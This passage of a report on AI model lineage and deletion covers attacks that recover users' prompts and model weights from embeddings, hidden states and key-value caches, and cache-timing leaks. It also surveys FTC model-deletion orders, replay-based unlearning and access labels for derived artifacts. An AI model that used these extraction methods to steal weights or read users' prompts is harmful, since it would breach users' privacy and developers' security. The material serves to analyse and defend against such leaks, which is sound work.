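A collection of texts and their embeddings can also be used to train a copy of the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers queried commercial embedding services and trained small local models that kept most of the originals' search performance. If E stores each passage beside its embedding, anyone who steals E can train a copy without querying M, so the laboratory's usage logs would not show the copying. The copy would imitate only M's embeddings, not its ability to write.

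Internal states can reveal the weights themselves. Many steps inside a model are plain matrix multiplications. If a step turns a list of numbers x into k = xW, then stacking the lists for many tokens gives

K = XW

and anyone who has both X and K can solve for W. If W has 4,096 rows, about 4,096 tokens with sufficiently different states are enough, which is roughly 3,000 words of text. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but extra tokens reduce the error. A dataset that includes both sides of such a step therefore contains part of M's weights, even though no file in it looks like a model. Most of the model also includes non-linear steps, so a dataset of states from a few places would not reveal all of it this way.

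### Recovering prompts from internal states

A prompt is much easier to recover from internal states than from an embedding, because the model computes a separate state for every token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost always lead to different final states. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and the proof shows that ordinary training doesn't move them there.

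To recover the prompt, an attacker needs the weights and the state at every position in one layer. The model reads from left to right, so the first state depends only on the first token. The attacker tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, keeps that token, and repeats the process at the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tested on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order instead took over an hour. The method also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with weights rounded to four bits.

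The attacker can also check whether the recovered text is correct. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower search that recovered up to 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts from GPT-2. Running a correctly recovered prompt through the model again reproduced the stolen states almost exactly, while the error for incorrect prompts was about ten billion times larger. The attacker can therefore identify a correct prompt without having the original text, but has no comparably decisive test for a fluent clinical summary.

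The theorem suggests that the final state alone might identify the whole prompt, but it assumes unlimited precision, and no efficient method exists for recovering the prompt from that state. The final state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at two bytes each. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens requires 17 bits per token, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible stored states. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and ordinary documents may still have distinct states, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

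When a state is stored for every token, the data grows with the text, so this limit disappears. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the recovery of a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of about 87 out of 100.

### Key-value caches

Services usually encrypt the connection between a user and a model. But Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, found that services almost always leave key-value caches unencrypted, both in storage and when moving them between machines, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down the answers. They recovered prompts from these caches by the same kind of guessing and matching, and the keys and values from any single layer were enough.

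Their experiments also provide evidence about the model that made the cache. They varied how closely the attacker's weights were related to that model's weights. The scores below measure how similar the recovered text was to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The base model of a fine-tuned target | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
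| A separately trained model | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

Anyone who has M might therefore be able to read a cache made by the fine-tune F, so a leak of M's weights could also expose F's users. The test could also help identify a cache of unknown origin, because if M's weights can decode it, M or a closely related model probably made it. But Luo and colleagues tried only one fine-tuned model and one unrelated pair, so nobody knows how reliable this would be. The unrelated pair, LLaMA and Llama 2, have almost the same architecture, although Luo and colleagues describe their architectures as different. The more important difference is that Meta trained the two models separately.

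Prompts can leak even if nobody steals the cache. Some services let different users share cached states so that the model doesn't have to process the same opening text twice. As *CachePrune* (2026) explains, an attacker can send a guess at part of someone else's prompt and watch for signs that the service reused the cache, such as a faster reply. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical in modern systems that reuse the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. That holds for unpredictable text, but if a company fills in a template the attacker knows, the attacker may need to guess only a name or a diagnosis.

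Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but slows responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches delayed the first token of the answer by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for the 70-billion-weight model. To protect caches that are stolen, Luo and colleagues propose scrambling the stored numbers with secret, reversible operations. This reduced the recovered text to noise and mostly added less than 1 per cent to response times.

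### Activation datasets

Researchers who study how models work internally often save states on purpose. They run a large body of text through the model, record the states at chosen layers, and analyse them later. The dataset usually contains a list of numbers for each token at each chosen layer, and some link to the original text.

The size depends on the number of tokens, the number of layers saved and the width of the model, which is how many numbers each state contains. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. At two bytes per number, saving every layer's output for 100 million tokens takes up

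100,000,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 26 terabytes

That is about 1,600 times the size of the model's weights. The activations from one layer take up 819 gigabytes, while the text takes up about 400 megabytes at four bytes per token.

Despite their size, these datasets are easy to leave out of an inventory. A scan for weights won't find them because they aren't in a recognizable model format, and a scan for personal documents will miss them if the text is stored elsewhere. They often begin as scratch files for one experiment, and staff who can recompute them at any time have little reason to register them, even though they may be valuable to a thief.

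Elaasar and Lopes's study gives an example of such a leftover. Before training the second model in their attack, they ran the first one over the whole training set and saved its guesses to disk. For text-embedding-3-small, this cache took up about 192 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much as either attack model. An inventory that listed only the training data and the finished models would have missed it.

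For each activation dataset, the laboratory should record the hashes of the model and the text, the layers saved, the location of every copy and a deletion date. The entry should link to the records for both the model and the text, because either may be the more sensitive. Activations computed from public web pages reveal nothing private about the input but may still expose the model.

### A deleted document whose embeddings remain

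Suppose a user asks the laboratory to delete a document, and staff delete the file but forget about E. If E also stores the text of each passage, as DSK's guidance describes, the document is plainly not deleted. It is harder to say whether the document is deleted if E stores only the embeddings.

One can reasonably argue that the document is gone, since nobody can open or read it. If the passages were several hundred tokens long, no published method reliably recovers their wording, and any text an attacker did recover might be partly invented. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, Hamburg's data protection commissioner made a similar argument in 2024, holding that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns the original records into abstract mathematical representations. The same reasoning could apply to embeddings, which are also abstract representations.

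But the comparison with weights is weak. Training mixes information from millions of documents into the same weights, while each embedding in E comes from one passage and has its own row in the store. Also, Hamburg's analysis was about training data, not what a model computes from a particular user's text.

The better argument against calling the document deleted is that the stored embeddings can be searched without inverting them. Someone with access to E and M can embed a sentence such as "the patient has diabetes" and see which stored embeddings are close to it. Someone who also has a copy of the document can embed its passages and find near-identical entries, which is strong evidence that the laboratory once held it. Neither test requires the passages to be short.

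Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) uses this kind of reasoning in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* to argue that embeddings made from personal data are as a rule still personal data, because a similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying content. Since the commissioner's objection is to search, adding noise to embeddings or rounding them is a poor answer to the legal problem, as these methods are attractive because they leave search working.

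The Bavarian guidance is for public bodies and doesn't discuss this case directly. But if an embedding is still personal data, a valid request to erase the person's data should cover it. The laboratory could hardly claim that deletion is too difficult, since DSK points out that information in an embedding store is easy to delete, unlike information a language model has learned. A document with no personal data falls outside these rules, although a contract with the customer may still require the laboratory to delete everything made from it.

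On balance, the laboratory should not tell the user that it has deleted the document while it still has the embeddings. This matters even more if it still has any copy of the document's states in A, because the laboratory has M's weights and could recover the exact text.

Staff should remove a document's embeddings first and the file itself last. If E's document identifiers are missing or wrong, staff can still find the right entries by embedding the document again and searching for matches, but only while they have the document.

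## What it takes to delete a model and everything made from it

Suppose a regulator finds that the laboratory trained M partly on private messages it had collected unlawfully, and orders it to delete M. Weeks later, the laboratory reports that it has deleted M. "Deleted" could mean four things here, and good evidence for one may be useless for the next.

| Claim | What has to be gone | Main evidence |
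|---|---|---|
| The named files are gone | The 140-gigabyte file of M's finished weights | The storage system's deletion log and a scan for the file's hash |
| Every copy and backup is gone | The same weights in backups, on test machines and with contractors | A record of every location, scans of all storage, and statements from outside holders |
| Every descendant is gone | The 200 checkpoints, F, G, S, D, E, A and X | A complete forward search, then evidence of deletion for each artifact |
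| The source's influence is gone from what remains | Any effect of the messages on the models the laboratory keeps | A record of retraining without the messages |

Even the first claim can be wrong if the storage system keeps parts of F only as differences from M's weights. Staff then have to save F as a full file, or delete it too, before the system can remove all of M's weights.

Backups are the main obstacle to the second claim, because many backup systems don't let anyone edit old backups and discard them only after some months. A laboratory that plans ahead can encrypt each checkpoint with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable at once, wherever it is stored. Decrypted copies remain readable, however, and every machine that ran M needed one.

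Scanning for M's hash finds only exact copies. Staff have to compare weights to find quantized copies, which behave very much like M.

The third claim depends on the forward search, and even a log that rarely omits a copy is unlikely to include every one. The claim also depends on which rule of derivation the regulator applies. Cisco's definition, for example, doesn't cover the synthetic dataset D.

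The fourth claim is different because the laboratory keeps a repaired version of M. It could continue to sell the model and truthfully say that the messages no longer influence it. Different training data can in principle produce the same weights, so nobody can check this from the weights alone, and the evidence has to come from the process that produced them.

### Searching before deleting

Deleting M also destroys the best means of finding its relatives. Weight comparisons need M's weights, and the behavioural test for students needs M's answers, preferably including reasoning that customers never saw. The laboratory should therefore work in this order:

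1. Stop every job that reads M or one of its descendants, so that the list stops growing.
2. Search forward through the log, and compare M's weights with any model files that have no entry.
3. Record the hashes of everything found, and give the regulator M's watermark key (if it has one), a set of its answers and a small sample of its weights.
4. Delete the copies and descendants, and M's own file last.
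5. Scan again, and repeat the scan until the last old backup has expired.

The sample of M's weights used in the third step is itself derived from M, so a broad deletion order would cover it. For a model with seven billion weights, modelDNA's sample is about 1.6 per cent of the file, which is far too little to run the model but enough to recognize a fine-tune. The sample would be safer with the regulator than with the laboratory.

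### US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was the first agency to make a company delete models along with the data they were trained on. Its *Final Order* of November 2019 concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested personal data from Facebook users and trained advertising algorithms on it. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from it. It also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury and name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

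That list of names amounts to a forward search of one step. The FTC could have used it to decide where to look next, but the people on it didn't have to delete anything unless they were acting with the company. The order probably achieved little in practice. Cambridge Analytica had closed in 2018, as The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* pointed out, and it didn't oppose the FTC's motion, so there may have been nobody left to do the search.

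The second case, in 2021, involved a working business. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and had trained face recognition on its users' photos. The FTC alleged that it had misled them about this, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines:

- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
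- 90 days to delete face embeddings, unless the user had by then expressly agreed to them;
- 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

A user's consent could therefore allow an embedding to be kept, but not a model. Naming embeddings separately also avoided the dispute over whether they can be kept after the source document is deleted.

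Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement, and the FTC could demand records and interview staff who agreed to it. The order didn't mention backups, though "delete or destroy" presumably included them. Everalbum could keep a file if another law required it, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, but its sworn statement had to describe the file and the reason for keeping it. Once that requirement ended, Everalbum had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted the file.

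The two orders describe the link between data and model differently, which could matter for a student model. If Everalbum had trained a second model only on the first one's answers, the 2019 wording would almost certainly have required it to delete that student, because the student "originated" from the photos through the first model. Under the 2021 wording, Everalbum could have argued that it never used a photo to develop the student, and the FTC could have replied that it used the photos indirectly. No court has settled the point, and when Wilf-Townsend published *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), a law review article on these orders, none had ruled on model deletion at all, because the FTC's privacy cases nearly always end in settlements.

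Wilf-Townsend traces the later orders up to January 2025:

| Year | Company | Models it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Those built with children's data from its weight-loss app |
| 2023 | Ring | Those built by reviewing and labelling customers' videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| 2023 | Edmodo | Those built with data its education service had collected unlawfully |
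| 2024 | Rite Aid | Those derived from customers' photos and videos in its face recognition program |
| 2024–25 | Avast, X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics | Those built from the consumer data at issue in each case |

The FTC didn't use the remedy every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings and using them to train speech recognition. The resulting order stopped Amazon from using deleted recordings for future models but let it keep the models it had already trained. Wilf-Townsend notes that some commentators have mistakenly counted this as a model deletion order.

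### What Clarifai deleted

In September 2014, the chief executive of Clarifai, a company that makes image recognition software, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for its users' photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos with users' locations and demographic details, although its privacy policy didn't allow this. OkCupid signed no agreement with Clarifai and set no limits on how the photos could be used.

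The FTC sued in March 2026 and settled immediately. Reuters's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. It also reports that on 16 April Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had deleted "any models trained on the data" and had never passed the data on to anyone else. The certification Reuters described was for the data, and the claim about the models is known only from Trahan's office.

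None of the published case documents required Clarifai to delete anything. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds two companies, OkCupid's operator and its affiliate Match Group Americas, and forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal information. It has no deletion clause, and Clarifai is not a party. The FTC's complaint didn't ask for deletion either, and both sides told the court in the *Joint Motion to Enter Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the order would "fully resolve this matter". Clarifai may have privately promised the FTC that it would delete the photos, but the FTC didn't mention such a promise when it announced the settlement.

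Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order also lacks the privacy program that many earlier orders required. Trahan said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". But an Everalbum-style clause would not have covered the models, because Clarifai, which trained them, wasn't a defendant. The FTC could at most have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete the photos, and OkCupid had no contract that would let it insist. The FTC would have had to bring a case against Clarifai to bind it, and the agency didn't accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing.

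Clarifai has clearly made the first of the four claims for the photos. Its statement to Trahan's office partly makes the second and third, but leaves a gap of more than eleven years. Engineers often start a new model from an old one's weights or use an old model to label new data. A face recognition model from 2020 might therefore have descended from one trained on the OkCupid photos without being trained on any of them itself. Readers could take "any models trained on the data" to include or exclude that model.

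Outsiders can check very little of this. The court documents show that the photos were transferred, but not what Clarifai did with them. Clarifai didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive elsewhere, through licensing or in derived models. Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data, but that doesn't establish whether it had shared the models.

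Testing Clarifai's current products wouldn't help much. A good face recognition system can match photos of people who were never in its training data, so recognizing a former OkCupid user doesn't prove that the system was trained on that person's photos. Comparing the current models with the deleted ones would be more informative, but it requires the weights of both, and Clarifai says it no longer has the old weights. If Clarifai had published the old models' hashes and training dates before deleting them, with a list of the models built from them, customers could at least have checked the files they held.

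### Too broad, or beside the point

Wilf-Townsend's main objection to model deletion is that the FTC's usual wording, which covers models built "in whole or in part" from unlawfully used data, amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using those works, or even a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, that wording would have required the destruction of the whole model.

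Supporters of the orders often call them "algorithmic disgorgement", after the rule that wrongdoers must give up their profits. Wilf-Townsend points out that ordinary disgorgement covers only the profit attributable to the wrong. An order to delete a whole language model because of one blog post takes far more than that. It also lets anyone with a small claim extort the developer, who would pay almost anything to keep the model.

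The argument for ordering deletion is that other penalties leave the model in use. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine wouldn't remove the value that the data had added to YouTube's algorithm. A model can also keep revealing private information or making inferences about people long after its owner has deleted the training data. A company that keeps an unlawful model can use it to help train the next one.

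Both positions are reasonable for different models. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the orders so far were plausibly proportionate, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialized tools mostly from the data in dispute. Deletion is more likely to be disproportionate for general-purpose models. Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the developer was, who would suffer more, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Courts already weigh similar factors when a building stands slightly over a neighbour's boundary. If the builder made an honest mistake and demolition would be very costly, they often let the building stay and make the builder pay.

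A proportionality test is fairer but much harder to apply. The regulator can enforce the "in part" rule by finding one path in the lineage graph from the messages to M, but to apply Wilf-Townsend's test it needs to know what M would have been worth without them. The messages' share of the training tokens is a poor guide, because about 1,000 well-chosen answers noticeably improved a small model's maths in the distillation experiments. The answer is still obvious for Shakespeare and GPT-4, but it may not be for a fine-tune such as F, where a small dataset gives the model its whole purpose.

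Deletion can also be a poor remedy for the harm. If the problem is that a model reproduces certain texts, a filter on its outputs might fix most of it at far lower cost. If the developer has already released the weights, a deletion order may come too late to help anyone. Deletion also destroys a model that may have scientific or medical value. A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order can sell the developer the right to enforce it, so a valuable model may survive, but a public agency can't comfortably accept money to let a lawbreaker continue. Wilf-Townsend cites the commentator Jeremy Straub, who would rather open such models to the public than destroy them.

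### Replaying training without the data

Removing the unlawful data's influence from M would avoid the choice between keeping M and destroying it. The surest way to do this is to retrain M without the data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that repeats only the necessary part of the training and gets exactly the same result each time.

The system has to be running during the original training. It processes data in small groups called microbatches, and for each one it logs which examples were in it, the seed for any random choices, the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move) and the optimizer step to which it contributed. When a deletion request arrives, the system does the following:

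1. It finds the first step that used any of the deleted examples.
2. It loads the latest checkpoint from before that step.
3. It makes a new copy of the training data that leaves out the deleted examples.
4. It repeats the rest of the training with the same seeds and learning rates, putting a dummy text with zero weight wherever a deleted example used to be.

To get an exact result, the system adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing one example from an average would change how much each of the others counts. The system also skips any step that has no examples left, because Adam's running averages carry over from earlier steps and would change the model's weights even without data.

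Abdullah X compared the result of each replay with a separate run that followed the same rules. For a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the two matched bit for bit in four tests, in which the deleted examples came early, in the middle, late or at random. They also matched for a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model after a random 5 per cent of examples were removed, and for a small Llama model after 400 of 4,000 examples were removed. The optimizer's state matched as well.

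Exact results make the fourth claim much easier to check. A verifier who has the log, the clean checkpoint and the remaining data can repeat the replay and compare a single hash with the laboratory's. If the results matched only roughly, the verifier would have to judge whether the differences came from rounding or from data that the laboratory had secretly kept.

However, more than one model can count as "the model trained without the data". When Abdullah X removed the examples and closed the gaps, so that later examples moved up into earlier batches, the weights differed in all four tests. Neither version was trained on the deleted data. The replay also keeps every other choice the same, so if the laboratory had used the unlawful messages to train a filter that chose some of M's other documents, those documents would still be in the replay.

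The method works only if the developer kept the log and a checkpoint from before the first use of the data. The experiments covered further training of existing public models, not their original pretraining. They ran on a single GPU with fixed software, because different hardware can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. M's training state takes up 980 gigabytes, far too much for one GPU, so the laboratory would first have to make a run across many machines exactly repeatable.

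The log would take up about 29 gigabytes, compared with 196 terabytes for the checkpoints, if each microbatch held four texts of 8,192 tokens. M's 15 trillion tokens would then make about 458 million entries, each taking 32 bytes plus eight bytes for each text's identifier. The laboratory would also have to keep all the remaining training data for as long as it might receive deletion requests.

The main cost is computing. If k unlawful documents are scattered at random through a training run that uses each document once, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, and the laboratory has to repeat the remaining k/(k + 1) of the run. At the prices used earlier for the distillation examples, training M once costs about $8.75 million.

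| Unlawful documents | Average share of training to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4.4 million |
| 9 | 90% | $7.9 million |
| 99 | 99% | $8.7 million |

Removing a large set of messages would therefore mean retraining M almost from the beginning, as Abdullah X acknowledges for scattered requests in general. The method saves much more if the data was used late in training, for instance in fine-tuning. A developer can prepare for deletions by dividing the data among several separate models and combining their answers. Only the affected models then need retraining, but the developer has to give up the single large model.

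Replaying M also does not change its descendants. F, G, S, D and every checkpoint saved after the first unlawful message still contain that message's influence. The laboratory would have to replace those checkpoints with ones from the replay, fine-tune F again from the new M, repeat the merge, generate a new D and train a new S. The lineage graph shows the order for this work, since each artifact can be rebuilt only after its parents.

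### Training a student on an unlearned model

Methods that need less computing power change a finished model directly, for example by training it to do badly on the unwanted material. Wilf-Townsend cites tests in which such methods left private information recoverable and made the model worse at other things. These methods often only suppress an ability, and a little more training brings it back.

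*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens even in an ideal case. The researchers took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, until their outputs were almost the same. The first model still relearned the ability much faster than the second, so its weights must have retained something that didn't show in its outputs. But when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, on an unlearned model's outputs, it was much slower to relearn the ability, because it had copied the unlearned model's behavior but not the ability hidden in its weights.

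Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They suppressed the ability, blended random noise into a copy of the weights, and trained the noisy copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. If that ratio held at M's scale, the process would cost about $5 million to $7 million, but the experiments used small models and simple abilities such as multiplication.

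These results complicate the rule that every descendant must be destroyed. A student of the unlearned M would count as derived "in whole or in part" from the unlawful messages, so the laboratory would have to destroy it. Yet the student might retain less of the messages' influence than the unlearned M does, and distillation may be what removed it.

That is a good argument against treating all students alike, but it doesn't justify exempting the existing student S, which learned from M before any unlearning. It also doesn't show that students are generally clean. If unlearning only hid a trait, the teacher might still pass it on through subliminal learning, especially to a student that started from the same weights. The evidence supports an exemption only for a student that started from random weights, learned from a teacher after unlearning, and then resisted attempts to retrain the ability.

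Whether a regulator should grant the exemption depends on the purpose of the order. If the order is meant to stop a model from revealing private messages or helping with something dangerous, a student that can't easily relearn to do so satisfies it. The student doesn't satisfy an order meant to take away what the developer gained by breaking the law, because the messages may have made M slightly better at ordinary conversation, and the student will have learned that too.

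### Why a complete lineage graph is not enough

A laboratory with excellent records might argue that it can prove deletion as follows:

1. The lineage graph lists every copy and descendant of M.
2. The laboratory can delete whatever is on the list.
3. Once everything on the list is gone, it stays gone.
4. So nothing made from M remains.

Suppose the laboratory had licensed F to a hospital, which runs it on its own computers. The log gives the file's hash, location and date of delivery, so the first premise holds, but the second doesn't. If the contract allows it, the laboratory can demand that the hospital delete the file, but it will receive only a statement that the hospital has done so, which is only as reliable as the hospital's own records. The merge G is harder to delete, because the owner of its other parent may have a right to keep it.

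The third premise fails when weights are openly released. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order for Meta to delete its Llama models wouldn't reach the millions of copies that other people hold, since court orders don't usually bind people who weren't part of the case. Even if a developer listed every copy of a published model and persuaded all but one holder to delete it, the last holder could put it back online the same day. Wilf-Townsend is unsure what a court should do, because ordering deletion would do little for the victims, but not ordering it would reward the developer for having spread the model so widely.

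The first premise fails for the outside company's model X, because the laboratory has no record of X's training and can't list it. No laboratory that sells access to a model can know everything its customers made from the answers, so limiting the argument to complete lists would make it useless. Behavioural tests might raise a strong suspicion about X, but they are sometimes wrong, and a regulator would need a separate case against the company before it could order X destroyed.

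The graph isn't strictly necessary either. A laboratory that wiped every disk it owned would get rid of all its copies of M without knowing where any of them were. With a good graph, it can delete M and its descendants, keep everything else, and make a sworn statement precise enough to be proved false. For M, an honest statement would give the date, list the 206 deleted descendants and their hashes, name the hospital, and disclose that at least one customer bought enough answers to train its own model.

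## Making access limits follow the derivatives

A laboratory that keeps M must decide who may use each of its descendants. The obvious approach is for each artifact to inherit the limits on whatever it was made from. Computer scientists worked out a rule for this in the 1970s, with military files in mind.

### Labels that pass from input to output

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives every file or variable in a system a security class, and specifies which classes information may flow between. If a program computes a result from inputs a₁ to aₙ, then

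class(result) = class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ)

where ⊕ is the *least upper bound*, the lowest class that all the inputs may flow into. With ranked levels such as confidential and secret, this is simply the strictest input's level. With separate categories it is the union, so a result can be more restricted than any of its inputs. For example, a file that combines medical and financial records may go only to places that are allowed to hold both.

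In the laboratory, F, the student S, the synthetic dataset D and every checkpoint would take M's label. The merge G would take both M's label and the outside model's. The embedding store E would take M's label plus the limits on the documents, and the activation cache A would take M's label plus the limits on users' prompts. The outside company's model X should also take M's label, but the laboratory can't attach a label to another company's file.

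The rule also covers information that passes without anyone copying it. Denning considers the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0". If b is nonzero before and after, an observer learns that a isn't zero, although the program never changed b. The same reasoning applies when M only scores answers that people wrote. Its scores determine which answers enter the training set, so both the set and the resulting model take M's label, even though that model would count as independent under Cisco's definition.

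### Why almost everything ends up restricted

Under this rule, labels can rise but never fall. Suppose that 5 per cent of a laboratory's files carry M's label, and that staff make each new file from three existing ones chosen at random. About 14 per cent of the new files will carry the label. If staff make three more generations in the same way, each from the files of the previous one, the share rises to 37 per cent, then 75 per cent, then 98 per cent.

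Soon a spam filter trained on M's answers, a log of its test scores and an index of the staff handbook all need the same clearance as M. The laboratory then has to clear nearly everyone, which defeats the purpose of the limits, or its staff will find ways around the system.

A laboratory can lift an inherited restriction through *declassification*, a recorded decision to lower an artifact's label. The record should include the artifact's hash, the restriction lifted, the supporting evidence, the person who approved the decision and a date for review. Anything made from the artifact afterwards inherits the lower label, but the lineage graph keeps the path back to M. If someone later discredits the evidence, the laboratory can search forward from that decision and restore the restriction on every descendant it still holds.

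### What the limit is for

Judging a declassification requires knowing what the restriction protects. A limit on the *weights* stops people from running or altering their own copy of M. A limit on *capability* stops them from doing something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, whichever file they use. A limit that protects *safeguards* lets people use the model only with its refusals and filters in place. A limit on *personal data* protects the people described in training data, prompts or documents.

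The table includes Q, a 4-bit copy of M that the laboratory might make to run on cheaper machines.

| Artifact | M's weights | M's capability | M's safeguards | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints | An earlier version | Most of it | Often none yet | Whatever M had memorized by then |
| F, a fine-tune | Slightly changed | Most of it, plus new skills | Refusals may be weaker | M's, plus the fine-tuning data |
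| G, a merge | A share, through F | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Possibly from both parents |
| Q, a quantized copy | Rounded | Nearly all | Refusals but no outside filters | Nearly all of M's |
| S and X, students | None, if they started elsewhere | Whatever they learned | Only refusals they learned | Whatever M's answers revealed |
| D, a synthetic dataset | None | Can teach some of it | None | Whatever the text contains |
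| E, an embedding store | None | Search only | Not relevant | The documents |
| A, an activation cache | Sometimes recoverable in part | None by itself | Not relevant | Users' prompts |

With a single "restricted" label, the laboratory would treat E like a copy of M's weights. With four separate labels, an engineer who is allowed to read the documents could work on E without clearance for the weights. The laboratory would still restrict E as tightly as the documents, because attackers can recover text from embeddings.

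### What could justify lowering a label

Lineage records can show whether the student S contains any of M's weights. If S was trained from random weights, it contains none. Capability needs testing, and the testers should be allowed to fine-tune S, because a little training can bring back an ability that didn't show up before. A sensible baseline is the best public model of similar size. If S is no better than that model at the dangerous task even after fine-tuning, restricting access to S achieves little. The personal-data label can be removed only after a separate search for private details that S learned from M's answers.

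The case for Q is much weaker. Rounding shrinks the file from 140 to 35 gigabytes and leaves most of the model's abilities intact, so Q is easier to steal than M and nearly as useful. It should keep M's labels unless tests show that rounding destroyed the restricted ability and that further training doesn't restore it.

Staff can search D for names and private details, and may then be able to lift its personal-data label. Reading D can't clear the other labels, because ordinary-looking text can pass on traits that no reader notices. The laboratory can test for these better by training student models on all of D, at least one of which starts from M's own weights, and comparing them with students trained on text from another source. It should also test D together with datasets it has already released, because a student might learn the dangerous skill from ten datasets combined even if it would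 learn too little from each one to matter.

The activation cache A should keep its labels for as long as it holds users' prompts, because anyone with M's weights may be able to recover the exact text. A cache computed from public web pages is a better candidate for release, provided it doesn't contain both the inputs and outputs of a calculation that someone could use to solve for the weights. Most caches take less work to delete than to investigate.

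### Enforcing the labels

The laboratory can encrypt each artifact with its own key and run a server that gives the key only to people and programs cleared for that artifact's labels. Lineage supplies the labels, so if staff tighten the limits on M, the server can tighten those on F and G at the same time. However, encryption doesn't control what a program writes after it has opened M. Denning describes two early systems that dealt with this by assigning each program a security class. A program could read only from classes whose information may flow into its own class, and write only to classes that may receive information from its own. Under that rule, a job that had read M could not save its results to an open folder.

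The software that loads models can also check each file's signature and refuse to run anything unsigned. With the lineage graph, it can refuse a signed model whose parent the laboratory has since recalled. These checks prevent mistakes by staff who use the approved software, but someone can bypass them by copying the file to a computer with different software.

Expiry dates suit caches and other short-lived files. By default, an artifact should expire no later than its earliest-expiring input, or the embedding of a prompt will outlive the prompt. This rule would retire a model as soon as any of its training data expired, so it needs exceptions that allow a later date, and each exception has to count as a declassification. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes only, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. In its announcement,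 Anthropic doesn't say whether anything made from the traffic, such as a filter trained to recognize attacks, must also be deleted.

Scanning storage against the lineage log can catch files that these controls missed. An unregistered model should carry the labels of its closest known relative until someone explains where the model came from. Staff can look for that relative by comparing weights. Large unregistered files of numbers need the same caution, because they may be activation caches.

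These limits are harder to enforce once an artifact leaves the laboratory's systems. The hospital that runs F has to decrypt it and can then copy it. The laboratory could release the key only to a protected processor that proves which program it is running, and require the hospital to renew the key every month. If the laboratory sends an ordinary file instead, it can rely only on the contract. It has even less control over X, because no key or loading check applies to a model trained only on M's answers.

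### One model sold as two products

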